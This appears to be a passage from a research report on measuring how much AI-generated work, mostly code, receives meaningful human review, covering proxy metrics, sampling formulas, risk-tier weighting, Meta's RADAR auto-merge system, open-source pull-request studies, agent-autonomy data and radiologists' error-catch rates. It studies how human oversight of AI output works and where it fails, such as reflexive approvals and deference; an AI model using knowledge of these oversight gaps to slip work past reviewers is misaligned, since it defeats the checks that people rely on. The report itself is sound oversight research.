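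Time on screen is a useful warning sign when measured across a team. Meta (2022) worried that speeding up code reviews would lead to rubber-stamping, so it tracked "Eyeball Time", the total time that reviewers spent looking at a change. If that total falls as reviews get faster, it suggests that people are reading less. But the total can include idle time, and it leaves out time that engineers spend studying downloaded code elsewhere. Counts of review activity are weaker evidence still. When Meta began queuing up the next change for reviewers automatically, review actions per day rose by 17%, but that count includes accepting a change as well as commenting on it.

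A comment on a particular line is fairly good evidence that someone read that line. Bodkin and colleagues count comments per thousand lines, counting at most 20 per reviewer on each pull request so that a few reviews with many comments do not dominate. A lack of comments is much harder to interpret, because good code attracts few. Longer exchanges are also ambiguous. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a study in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code, which could reflect closer scrutiny or poorer code.

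Edits show that somebody wanted the work changed. At Meta, 59% of the changes from RACER, an AI tool for routine code maintenance, merged without human revisions, but that figure doesn't show how many of them anyone had read. The remaining 41% are not all evidence of careful review, since renaming a variable is also a revision. Rejections are not always evidence of careful review either, because many may only confirm what a failed test had already shown.

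Transcripts of people's work with AI agents could provide much more evidence. Bodkin and colleagues suggest using them to assess how concretely a person specified the task, how often they probed or questioned the agent's actions, how long they inspected its output, and how much they revised its documentation. A transcript in which an engineer asks why a payment can't go through twice, and then challenges the answer, is better evidence than any approval. But a transcript covers only the conversation, and it usually belongs to the person who directed the agent, who may not be the reviewer. Nobody has piloted most of these measures. Bodkin and colleagues offer them as leads for an auditor to follow up, and warn against inferring good comprehension from stable numbers or poor comprehension from changing ones.

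An organisation could later alter anything it logs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* describes the TRACE specification, which uses computer hardware to authenticate records of what AI agents did. That would help an outsider trust the list of AI outputs, but it wouldn't show how carefully a person had read them.

### The proposals of Chan and colleagues

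*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking how far AI companies have automated their own research and how that affects human oversight. Three of the metrics would supply parts of a review share, though none is itself a review share.

The closest is the "oversight effectiveness retrospective". A company would take AI outputs, which could be randomly selected pull requests, data analyses or logs of how someone monitored a training run. For each it would record:

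- whether a person reviewed it, and what kind of review that was
- how far AI systems helped with the review
- what defects came to light, and how severe they were
- whether the defects surfaced during review, after review but before production, or in production.

The company would then report the proportion of outputs with defects and how long the defects took to find, broken down by severity. Calculating a review share requires only the first entry on the list. The others would help show whether reviewed work is better than unreviewed work, although a fair comparison would have to allow for companies sending their riskiest work to reviewers.

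Chan and colleagues rate the feasibility of this metric as low to moderate. Defects in code are relatively easy to define, but people can reasonably disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific paper, and some come to light only long after publication. Existing checks may also be better at finding human mistakes than AI mistakes. Chan and colleagues rate the metric's sensitivity, meaning how reluctant a company might be to share the results, as moderate to high because it could expose poor oversight. They also warn that companies may define human review inconsistently, with some counting a quick glance and others requiring a detailed audit.

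Chan and colleagues' metric for researcher time allocation would use software to track how staff divide their working time, with an AI system classifying what is on each person's screen. One category is reviewing AI-generated outputs. The company would publish mean and median percentages for each activity. Chan and colleagues rate the metric as moderately feasible and its sensitivity as low to moderate. The software would miss time spent thinking away from the computer, and it can't measure mental effort. Time totals alone can't be used to calculate the review share, but comparing them with the number of approvals would show whether reviewers had enough time to do the reviews claimed.

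AI permission lists are easier to produce. A company would list which actions its AI systems may take, such as modifying production code or starting a training run, and what human approval each action needs, if any. Chan and colleagues rate the feasibility as moderate to high, because companies that use agents have to make these decisions anyway. Sensitivity is also moderate to high, since a detailed list could reveal weak points in security. But a permission list only describes policy. Managers may grant exceptions freely, and required approvals may be perfunctory. The list still puts a rough ceiling on the review share. If agents may merge 30% of changes without anyone's approval, the share cannot exceed 70% unless people also review changes that don't need approval.

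### Re-examining a sample

An organisation can estimate how many approvals were meaningful by having independent assessors check a random sample of approved outputs, called a re-examination sample. An assessor works out what a proper review of the output would have involved and looks for signs that it took place, such as a test run, a note on the file or a question to the agent. If the required grade is "understood", the assessor also has to talk to the reviewer.

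The assessor judges the review, not the output. A careful reviewer can miss an error, and code that nobody read can be correct. (Organisations can measure how many errors reviewers find by planting known ones.)

Several of Bodkin and colleagues' rules for comprehension audits would also work here. Under these rules, auditors give people too little notice to restudy the work, do not let them use AI to answer questions, and ask them to say when an answer relies on something they learned later. In a pilot, two auditors would grade separately before comparing notes, and Bodkin and colleagues would want them to agree at least 90% of the time. Assessors should also draw the sample every week or two, because a reviewer asked in December about a pull request from March will remember little of it.

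Suppose an organisation put 10,000 AI outputs into use in a quarter, and 8,000 of them have a recorded approval. Assessors re-examine 200 of those approvals, chosen at random, and find that 120 were meaningful. The formula is

review share = (approved outputs ÷ all AI outputs) × (meaningful approvals in the sample ÷ approvals in the sample).

That gives 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48, or 48%. Using the approval log alone would have given 80%. The formula counts the 2,000 outputs without an approval as unreviewed, so it slightly understates the share if some people review work and forget to record it.

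Another random sample of 200 would have produced a somewhat different answer. The standard error of the 60% is √(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 53% to 67% of approvals. Multiplying both ends by 0.80 gives a review share between about 43% and 53%. If the organisation repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true share.

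The interval accounts only for sampling error, and mistakes by the assessors can matter more. If they recognise every meaningful review but also accept a quarter of the nominal ones, perhaps because the reviewers talk convincingly, a measured 60% means that only about 47% of approvals were meaningful. The review share is then 37%, well below the bottom of the interval. Approvals that the assessors cannot classify are another source of error. If 20 of the 80 approvals not counted as meaningful were unclassifiable, dropping them would raise the share from 48% to 53%. Counting them as not meaningful is safer, because otherwise an organisation could raise its share by keeping poor records.

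The size of the sample should depend on its purpose. Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many random audits it takes to be likely to find at least one failure. If a quarter of the work would fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance of including a failure, because the chance that all 17 pass is 0.75 to the power of 17, or less than 1%. If only 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits. Seventeen audits would be enough to show that an organisation has a serious problem, but too few to measure its size. With 60% of approvals meaningful, a sample of 17 would give an interval of about 29% to 67% for the review share in the example. Halving the width of the original interval would take about 800 re-examinations.

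### Two companies with the same 48%

Suppose two companies each put 500 high-risk outputs and 9,500 other outputs into use, and 4,800 of each company's outputs actually receive meaningful review.

| | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk outputs meaningfully reviewed | 450 of 500 (90%) | 100 of 500 (20%) |
| Other outputs meaningfully reviewed | 4,350 of 9,500 (46%) | 4,700 of 9,500 (49%) |
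| All outputs meaningfully reviewed | 4,800 of 10,000 (48%) | 4,800 of 10,000 (48%) |
| High-risk outputs without meaningful review | 50 | 400 |

The second company lets through eight times as many high-risk outputs without a meaningful review, but the headline figure doesn't show this. High-risk work makes up only 5% of the total, so reviewing none of it would lower the figure by no more than five percentage points. The figure also creates a bad incentive. If a high-risk output takes two hours to review and another output takes ten minutes, a manager can raise the figure by skipping one high-risk review and doing twelve others instead.

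An organisation could instead weight each output by potential harm. If an error in a high-risk output is 50 times as harmful as an error elsewhere, the weighted share is 78% at the first company and 28% at the second. If it is ten times as harmful, the shares are 61% and 39%. The first company has the higher share either way, but the size of the gap depends on a weight that nobody can measure well. Publishing the share for each tier separately avoids having to choose a weight.

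Reporting separate figures for each risk tier requires a different sample. If all 500 high-risk outputs have approvals, a simple random sample of 200 from the 8,000 approvals would contain only 12 or 13 of them. The first company could instead re-examine 100 approvals from each tier. If it finds that 90 of the 100 high-risk approvals were meaningful, and 58 of the 100 drawn from the other 7,500, the high-risk share is 90%, give or take about six points. The combined estimate is still 48%, but its interval widens to between 41% and 55% because fewer of the re-examinations now come from the much larger tier. A usable figure for high-risk work is worth this loss of precision in the overall figure.

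### Which outputs reach a reviewer

In 2022 Meta said every change to its code had to be reviewed, "without exception". By 2026 it was running RADAR, a system that decides which changes a person needs to see. For AI-written changes, RADAR first checks that the source is eligible and that the code is not in an excluded area, such as systems subject to US financial reporting rules. The change must then score below a risk threshold, and an AI reviewer must rate every part of it safe with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. If it passes, it merges after a delay, during which a person can reject it. According to Adams and colleagues, RADAR has processed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000.

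Changes that merge this way have had only automated review, so they belong in the denominator of the review share but not the numerator. A company might prefer to exclude them from the denominator because its policy did not require human review. In the example above, excluding the 2,000 outputs without approval would raise the share from 48% to 60% without any additional human review.

A low share can still be a sensible use of people's time if the work they review is well chosen. Adams and colleagues give the example of a risk score that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that go on to cause an incident. If engineers meaningfully reviewed only the flagged changes, the review share would be 10%, but it would include most of the changes that would cause an incident. The other 40% of those harmful changes would get no meaningful review. Adams and colleagues also report that changes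 handled by RADAR cause incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes. RADAR selects low-risk changes, so this comparison cannot show how many incidents human review would have prevented.

Small technical choices can greatly change the share of answers sent for human review. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort 1,200 questions to the UK Prime Minister by topic under eight reasonable configurations. Accuracy hardly varied, from 68.2% to 70.3%. Yorke then applied the same rule to all eight, that any answer scoring below 0.99 would go to a human. The rule flagged 0.9% of answers in one configuration and 41.0% in another. Each score came from the probability that the model gave to a topic code, and in some configurations the procedure could read that probability before the model had reached its final answer. The review was hypothetical, but an agency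 that properly checked every flagged answer could have had a review share of 1% or 41%, depending on the configuration, with about the same accuracy.

Sending people only the answers on which the configurations disagreed would not have solved the problem. On 191 questions, all eight configurations chose the same topic but human coders had chosen a different one, so nobody would have reviewed those answers.

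### Cost and employee privacy

If each re-examination takes an hour, a sample of 200 takes 200 hours a quarter, or about five weeks of one person's time. A larger organisation needs hardly any more time, because precision depends mainly on sample size. Two hundred approvals drawn from 80,000 give almost the same interval as 200 drawn from 8,000. Sampling is harder for a small firm with 300 approvals a quarter, which would have to re-examine a large part of them.

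Testing whether people understand the work takes much more time. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 comprehension audits at a frontier lab would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time, or about 45 hours per audit, plus 150 hours of staff time, not counting training and system access. Each audit covers far more work than a typical pull request, but even at a tenth of the auditor time each, 200 re-examinations would take about 900 hours. An organisation could reserve interviews for the high-risk tier and rely on files and logs for the rest.

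Better evidence about reviewers also means closer surveillance of them. Chan and colleagues note that time-tracking software could worry employees, and transcripts may contain half-formed ideas and admissions of confusion that people would not want a manager to read. Reviewers who know they are being timed may also leave the page open longer. An organisation can reduce the intrusion by logging activity only inside the review tool, publishing totals by team, and letting assessors see individual records only for the outputs in their sample. Bodkin and colleagues want failed audits to have no effect on anyone's performance review. The same protection makes sense for re-examination, because assessors depend on reviewers to admit when they did not read something.

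### What a usable disclosure would contain

Readers need enough information to recalculate the share and see which decisions affected it. The first company's disclosure might look like the example below, which uses invented definitions and the figures from the stratified sample.

| What to publish | High-risk tier | Other outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Unit and period | Pull requests merged from July to September | The same |
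| What counts as AI-made | AI wrote most of the version first submitted | The same |
| What the tier covers | Code that handles payments or personal data | All other code |
| Lowest grade that counts as meaningful review | Understood | Checked |
| AI outputs put into use | 500 | 9,500 |
| Recorded approvals before use | 500 | 7,500 |
| Rule for reaching a reviewer | Every change | Changes above a stated risk score |
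| Merged after automated review only | 0 | 2,000 |
| Approvals re-examined, and by whom | 100, by an outside firm | 100, by an internal team that did none of the reviews |
| Meaningful, nominal, undetermined | 90, 7, 3 | 58, 36, 6 |
| Review share, with 95% interval | 90% (84% to 96%) | 46% (38% to 53%) |

The company should also report the number of outputs whose origin it could not establish, the number that reviewers rejected and, for software, the share calculated by line of code. If it wants to publish the overall 48% as well, it should print that figure next to the figures for the two tiers.

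## What do existing measurements show?

Most of the measurements below come from software, because open-source projects keep their pull requests public and researchers can see who reviewed them without a company's cooperation. The measurements record whether a person approved a change, commented on it or stepped in while an agent was working. None of them shows how many of those people examined the work properly.

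### Review rates in open-source AI projects

Bodkin and colleagues studied 2,135 code repositories from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. They compared January to March 2024, before the coding agents that the study can detect were available, with October 2025 to June 2026. They counted formal reviews within eight weeks by a person other than the author, which is close to counting recorded approvals.

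| Merged pull requests | Reviewed, early 2024 | Reviewed, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI use detected | 77–78% | 79% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| AI use detected | none detected | 71% | none detected | 1.4 |
| Accounts submitting in bulk | 49% | 20% | 1.8 | 0.8 |

The review rate stayed near 80% where the study detected no AI use. Where it did detect AI use, the rate was lower in every month, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap varied a lot and was about one point in December 2025 and 18 points in February 2026.

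The gap disappears under a different weighting. The figures in the table pool all pull requests, so a repository that merges 5,000 of them counts 50 times as much as one that merges 100. Bodkin and colleagues also calculated each repository's own rate and weighted it by the number of core contributors. In June 2026 this gave 78.1% with detected AI use and 78.2% without. Most likely, the gap comes from projects that merge many AI pull requests relative to their number of core developers, and reviewers elsewhere treat AI code much like any other. The weighted AI figure has an uncertainty of four or five points either way, so there could still be a small difference. The pooled figure is the relevant one here because a review share counts outputs.

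The bulk accounts are 42 users who each merged at least 300 pull requests in some quarter of the study. Bodkin and colleagues defined them by volume alone and drew no conclusion about how much AI they use. The share of these accounts' pull requests reviewed by people fell steeply, partly because new repositories entered the data. In the 332 repositories that were active in every quarter, people still reviewed 44% of the bulk accounts' pull requests in June 2026.

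These accounts matter because their share of merged pull requests grew from 4.7% in early 2024 to 15.2% in the second quarter of 2026. Across all three groups, the review rate fell from about 76% in early 2024 to about 68% in June 2026. Ordinary pull requests without detected AI use did not contribute to that fall.

Some AI use leaves no trace, so the group without detected AI use contains some AI-written code, which probably makes the gap look too small. Suppose a third of that group's pull requests in June were AI-written and had the same 71% review rate as the detected ones. The rate for the human-written remainder would then be about 83%, and the gap would be 11 points instead of 8. The data also exclude any review done in a meeting or a chat channel.

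### Fewer comments per line

In early 2024 reviewers left about one comment for every 250 lines. By June 2026 they left one per 550 lines where the study detected no AI use, and one per 690 where it did. Bodkin and colleagues take this as a sign that reviewers are paying less attention.

Longer pull requests account for much of the decline. Dividing the study's totals by the number of reviewed pull requests shows that the average pull request without detected AI use grew from about 370 lines to 600. Reviewers left about 1.45 comments on each in early 2024 and 1.10 in June 2026, a fall of about a quarter, while comments per line fell by about half. Pull requests with detected AI use had almost the same number of comments in June, 1.11 each, although they averaged about 770 lines. Reviewers are still commenting, but they haven't kept up with the extra code. How worrying that is depends on what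 the extra lines are, because the count includes automatically generated files and code copied from other projects, which few people would read line by line.

Outside the bulk accounts, 20–26% of merged pull requests had a human comment on a specific line. Roughly three-quarters had a formal review, so about two-thirds or more of those reviewed had no such comment. The lack of comments doesn't prove that reviewers were careless, because good code attracts few comments.

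### Why other studies of pull requests disagree

Other researchers have counted human review of agents' pull requests and reached figures between 16% and 88%.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) sampled 3,000 GitHub repositories that contained work by both agents and people, and retrieved the full history of 2,860. In mid-2025, more than half of merged agent pull requests had no human review. By February 2026, the share with no human review had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the 14% for pull requests by people. This is the most encouraging trend in any of these studies, but the study counts a pull request as reviewed even if the only human in the review thread is its own author, who for agent work is usually the person who started the agent.

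Whether agents' code gets more or less independent review than people's code depends on whether the operator counts as a reviewer. In the average project over the whole period, the operator was the only human in the thread for 40.1% of agent pull requests, and somebody else took part in 25.4%. For pull requests by people, somebody other than the author took part in 48.0%. If the operator is an author checking their own work, agents' code gets about half as much independent review as people's code. If the agent is the author, the operator counts as a reviewer, and the share of agent pull requests with independent review rises to 65.5%, higher than for people's code. Agarwal and colleagues regard both readings as defensible.

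An operator's check should count towards the share of work reviewed if the operator really examined the code, because the AI, not the operator, wrote it. But a comment from the operator in the thread is weak evidence of that, and the operator may have the same misunderstanding that went into the instructions. Organisations would do better to report operator checks separately.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found much less human involvement. Of 33,596 agent pull requests in repositories with at least 100 stars (a GitHub user's mark of interest), 61.4% had no recorded review, and only agents had reviewed another 22.7%. People took part in reviewing the remaining 15.9%. The sample includes pull requests that never merged, and an approval without a comment counts as no review. In repositories that allowed a comparison, people took part in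 reviewing agents' pull requests (30.1%) about as often as other people's (30.8%).

The content of human comments differed far more. In those shared repositories, 25.9% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a failed test, compared with 1.6% on people's pull requests. Duma and colleagues classed most of the rest as direct human review, but that category includes comments such as "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me"), which would also fit a nominal review.

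The most recent count, also the smallest, is from Amplifying, which publishes an index of coding agents. It sampled 268 merged agent pull requests from July and August 2026, in repositories that belong to an organisation or have at least ten stars. A person other than the author had reviewed 45.5% of them. If this were a simple random sample, the 95% interval would be about 40% to 51%. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) contradicts its own figure in a headline stating that most merged agent work still passes a human.

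The rate was 79.5% for GitHub Copilot, 44.4% for Claude Code, and 32% for both Devin and OpenAI's Codex. Amplifying sampled up to 120 pull requests per agent regardless of how many each produces, so the combined rate of 45.5% probably gives Devin far more weight than weighting by output would. In one week in August, about 514,000 public pull requests carried Claude Code's marker and about 7,800 carried Devin's.

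| Study | Agent or AI pull requests counted | Whose involvement counts | Share with human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodkin and colleagues | Merged, June 2026 | Formal review by someone other than the author | 71% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Merged, February 2026 | Anyone in the thread, including the author | about 88% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Merged, average project, whole period | Someone other than the author | 25% |
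| Duma and colleagues | Merged or not | Anyone who left a comment | 16% |
| Amplifying | Merged, July–August 2026 | A reviewer other than the author | 45.5% |

The studies' findings also differ on the direction of change. Agarwal and colleagues found fewer agent pull requests going unreviewed, but they cite work by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. Both findings could be true. If a project starts requiring an approval for every agent pull request while its reviewers look less and less closely, the rate of recorded approvals would rise but the review share might not.

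### Approvals and interruptions while an agent works

AI companies can see what people do while an agent is still working, which public repositories don't show. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) drew on Claude Code sessions and on 998,481 tool calls that customers' software made through the company's public interface. A tool call is a single action by an agent, such as running a command or sending an email. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of these tool calls. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex.

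Claude did the classifying, and Anthropic's manual checks showed that it sometimes found human involvement where there was none. For example, it could mistake a customer's message that the agent was only sorting for instructions from a person in charge. Anthropic therefore treats the figures as upper bounds on human involvement at the time of the action. The figures don't cover later review, which staff at Anthropic's customers may do in systems that Anthropic can't see.

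Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, they did so in over 40%. Users also interrupted the agent more often as they gained experience, rising from about 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent) to about 9%. Anthropic attributes this pattern to experienced users watching for trouble instead of approving each step. The data fit that explanation, but Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

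The February figures describe Claude Code when it asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the setting. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August an automated check would decide on most actions for new sessions on several plans. A new measurement would therefore show much less manual approval, even if users were just as careful as before.

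The August announcement also reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of Claude's plans. Anthropic suspects that many people approve the prompts by reflex, though it had a reason to say so because it was replacing them. Most commands are harmless, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them. The rejected plans are better evidence that people were thinking, although someone can reject a sound plan because they want something else. Both decisions are about what the agent intends to do, and people make them before it produces the output that a reviewer would have to examine.

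### What an intervention says about review

OpenAI ran an AI classifier on researchers' sessions from January to July 2026 and found that people intervened at least once in more than half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. It excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. OpenAI uses the figure as evidence that agents still need a lot of steering on longer work, which is reasonable. But because the figure covers only successful tasks, it can't show how often people failed to step in when they should have.

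Anthropic's February study gives some idea of why people interrupt Claude Code. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the person already had enough help to carry on alone. Someone who corrects the agent has usually looked at what it was doing.

A falling intervention rate is hard to interpret because it can mean that an agent is making fewer mistakes or that people are missing more of them. Suppose an agent goes wrong in 20% of tasks and people step in every time. The intervention rate would fall to 5% if the agent improved until it went wrong in only 5% of tasks and people still noticed every case. It would also fall to 5% if the agent stayed the same and people began to miss three out of four errors. Inside Anthropic, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3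 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The higher success rate suggests that Claude made fewer mistakes, but Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded.

Interventions show that a person was present and following at least part of the work. An auditor could use them to choose where to look, for instance by questioning the people responsible for long tasks that finished without any intervention. But interventions cannot establish even a minimum share of work that received meaningful review, because someone can correct an agent during a task and later approve the finished code without reading it.

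### What engineers say about their own reviews

Surveys can cover how well reviewers understood what they approved, which logs don't record. Kerner reports that in the LeadDev survey, sponsored by the review vendor CodeRabbit, 82% of respondents said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it merges. Yet 58% said they understand the code's intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. On the five-grade scale from "opened" to "independently reproduced", many of these reviews would fall short of "understood", the minimum suggested for high-risk work. Some would still reach "checked", since a person can test a change thoroughly without following every line.

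Only 18% of respondents said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the rest of the system, and 68% said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need a closer look. The review load is also growing, with 67% reporting larger pull requests and half reporting that each developer opens at least 25% more pull requests than before AI tools. These findings all bear on whether reviewers have the information that meaningful review requires.

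The 82% is a share of respondents, not of code. If every respondent's company manually reviewed 60% of its AI-generated code, all of them could truthfully answer "most", and the figure would be 100%. Respondents may also overstate their diligence or count a quick skim as a manual review. Of the 377 respondents, 325 finished the survey. The 82% is more credible than the more pessimistic answers because it is the result least helpful to CodeRabbit, the survey's sponsor. CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that most of the company's own low-risk changes ship without human review.

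Few of these organisations could check the answers against their own records. In the survey, 24% of respondents said their organisations track no code review metrics, and 22% said theirs track defects that reach production. More, 30%, said theirs track AI use in tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge.

### Evidence from outside software

There is much less evidence on office, legal, medical and public-sector work. In a worldwide McKinsey survey of businesses in July 2024, 27% of respondents whose organisations used generative AI said employees reviewed all the content it produced before anyone used it, and a similar share said employees reviewed 20% or less. Respondents in legal, business and other professional services were more likely than others to say that people reviewed everything. The survey predates most agents. It also didn't measure what the review involved, so a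 lawyer who read an AI-drafted filing for grammar, as in *Mata v. Avianca*, could have counted as having reviewed it.

Nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's February data came from software engineering, while customer service, sales, finance and several other fields each accounted for no more than a few per cent. The actions included retrieving patients' medical records and placing cryptocurrency trades, though Anthropic couldn't tell whether all of these were real or part of a test. Human involvement was 73% overall but could vary widely between fields, and Anthropic did not publish figures for each one.

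Review rates from software are a poor guide to law, medicine or finance. A programmer can run a change to see whether it works, and can usually undo it later. Anthropic points out that verifying an agent's output in these other fields may take considerable effort. That could lead people to use AI less for work they can't easily check, or to use it anyway and check less.

### Why the figures cannot be combined

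In Bodkin and colleagues' data, people reviewed 71% of AI pull requests in June 2026, and in the LeadDev survey 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as well as human-written ones. Multiplying the two gives 18%, but this is not a valid estimate of how much AI code somebody both reviewed and understood. The 71% is a share of pull requests in public AI projects, while the 26% is a share of people at other organisations, some of whom may review a hundred changes a week and others none. Confident respondents might also do most of the reviewing, or very little of it.

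AI companies' figures use even smaller units. Suppose an agent makes 100 tool calls to produce one pull request. If an engineer approves 73 of them but never opens the finished code, the involvement rate is 73% and the review share is zero. If the engineer instead lets the agent run unattended, then spends two hours testing the result and tracing how it works, the involvement rate is zero and the review share is 100%.

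A usable estimate has to follow the same outputs from start to finish. For public AI projects, Bodkin and colleagues' 71% is a fair proxy for the share of AI outputs with a recorded approval, leaving aside operator checks and unrecorded reviews. Nobody has yet re-examined a sample of the same pull requests to judge whether their reviews were meaningful. If assessors found half of the reviews meaningful, the share of outputs that received meaningful review would be about 36%, and if they found 90% meaningful, it would be about 64%.

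## How often does human review catch errors?

Even a meaningful review can miss errors, so the review share alone can't show how many errors reach the people who rely on the work. That also depends on the catch rate, the proportion of the errors in reviewed work that the review finds. If *r* is the review share, *c* is the catch rate, and errors are equally common in reviewed and unreviewed work, the share of all errors that escapes is

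1 − *r* × *c*.

An organisation that reviews 90% of its AI outputs and catches 30% of the errors in those it reviews stops 27% of all errors. One that reviews only 50% but catches 70% of the errors in those stops 35%. A manager who raises the share of outputs reviewed by giving reviewers less time for each one could therefore let more errors through.

Errors cluster in some kinds of work. If reviewers choose the half of the work that contains 80% of the errors and catch 70% of those, they catch 56% of all errors.

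The number of errors that get past review also depends on volume. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) calculates it as the number of outputs, times the chance that each contains an error, times the chance that an error goes undetected. Suppose an agency's AI system produces 1,000 decisions a month, 4% of them wrong, and review stops half of the errors. Twenty wrong decisions go out each month. If volume grows to 8,000 while a better model halves the error rate, 80 go out, even if reviewers still catch half of the errors. Naito points out that institutions see only the errors they detect, so when tired reviewers catch fewer, it can look as though the AI has improved.

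### Experiments on people who check AI output

Most of the controlled experiments come from medicine. In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists graded mammograms (breast X-rays) for signs of cancer. Each image came with a suggested grade, which they believed was from a new AI product. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

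If a correct grade despite a wrong suggestion counts as a caught error, the catch rates were about 20% and 46%. A hospital that relied on the inexperienced readers could review every output and still miss 80% of the errors. Deference to the AI doesn't explain all of the misses, because the readers also got about a fifth of the images wrong when the suggestion was right. The AI system was simulated, and its suggestions were probably wrong far more often than those of a product that a hospital would keep using. It is hard to know which way that biases the catch rates, since readers would have better reason to trust a more accurate system.

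Wrong advice can also make people less accurate than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 healthcare professionals in which correct AI support made an accurate decision about ten times as likely, while incorrect support pushed accuracy well below the participants' unaided level. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) recounts older experiments on software that marks suspicious areas of a scan, in which wrong prompts made readers miss cancers they had spotted without help. It also describes an experiment in which people wrote all the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as AI-generated. Inaccurate advice reduced accuracy whatever its label, so reviewers of human work probably have much the same weakness.

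Grading a scan with a suggestion on the screen differs somewhat from checking a finished document. *CARE* (2026) reports a small randomised study of a task closer to document checking. Three clinicians compared AI-written summaries with the source documents and highlighted important sentences the summaries had left out. Software flagged possible omissions on some of the tasks, and all three clinicians highlighted more of the missing content with the flags. But they were also co-authors of the paper, which presents the result as preliminary.

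*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites the same work as finding that clinicians catch 50.4% of omissions when they have the source beside them, and treats this figure as an optimistic upper bound. It also cites a study in which twelve radiologists looked for missing words in reports. They found 61.8% on average, but individual rates ranged from 42% to 92%. When reviewers differ that much, an organisation can't assume that two teams with the same review share catch the same proportion of errors.

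Controlled experiments on people reviewing AI-written code or casework are scarce. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) summarises research in which developers over-trusted AI-generated code, skipped critical review and rated it as more secure than human-written code. It also cites a test in which 45% of AI code samples failed security checks. These findings suggest that AI-generated code often has flaws and that reviewers may not look closely for them, but they don't show what share of errors reviewers catch.

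### Why reviewers miss errors

Deferring to a system that is usually right can be sensible in each case and still defeat the purpose of review. Suppose an AI system decides 98% of claims correctly, a caseworker working alone decides 95% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the only possible answers are yes and no, they will disagree on 6.8% of claims, and the AI will be right in 72% of those disagreements. A caseworker who always defers to the AI will get more decisions right than one who always sticks to their own answer, but will catch none of the AI's errors. To do better than either, the caseworker needs evidence that settles the disagreement, such as a payslip.

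Catching errors takes effort, and according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. Showing them the AI's reasons does not reliably help and can increase their trust in wrong recommendations.

Rare errors are easier to miss. In a 2005 laboratory experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search cluttered pictures for a tool. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Errors in AI output can be about that rare. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) cites an evaluation in which clinicians checked nearly 13,000 AI-written summary sentences and found invented content in 1.47% of them. Omissions were more common, at 3.45%, but a reader can't spot them from the summary alone.

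Time pressure makes reviewers more lenient. At patent offices, a promotion can reduce the hours an examiner gets for each application. Naito cites research finding that after such promotions, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and that those patents were less likely to be valid.

Fluent writing may also hide errors, since people tend to judge text as true when it is easy to read. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that generative AI's assured tone worsens deference, but reports finding no study that tested this directly. In experiments that Naito cites, however, people rated the same content as less accurate when it carried an AI label. A reader who vaguely distrusts a whole report can still miss a wrong figure in it.

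Reviewers may become worse at reviewing if AI does the work they used to learn from. In randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), which Bodkin and colleagues cite, developers learned an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI help. Using AI impaired their understanding of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code, all of which a code reviewer needs. The developers were learning something new, so the result applies more to future reviewers than to engineers who learned the code before AI arrived.

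Bodkin and colleagues also cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation. Reviewers might do the same if they know that assessors may re-examine their approvals.

### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

An organisation knows how many errors its reviewers found but not how many they missed. It can estimate the share they catch by planting known errors in the review queue and counting how many the reviewers find.

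Airports have tested baggage screeners this way since around 2000. Threat image projection software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scan of a passenger's bag. The screener flags the bag or lets it pass, then sees a message that it was a test. Managers get a hit rate for each screener, and the screeners get practice at spotting objects they almost never see in real luggage.

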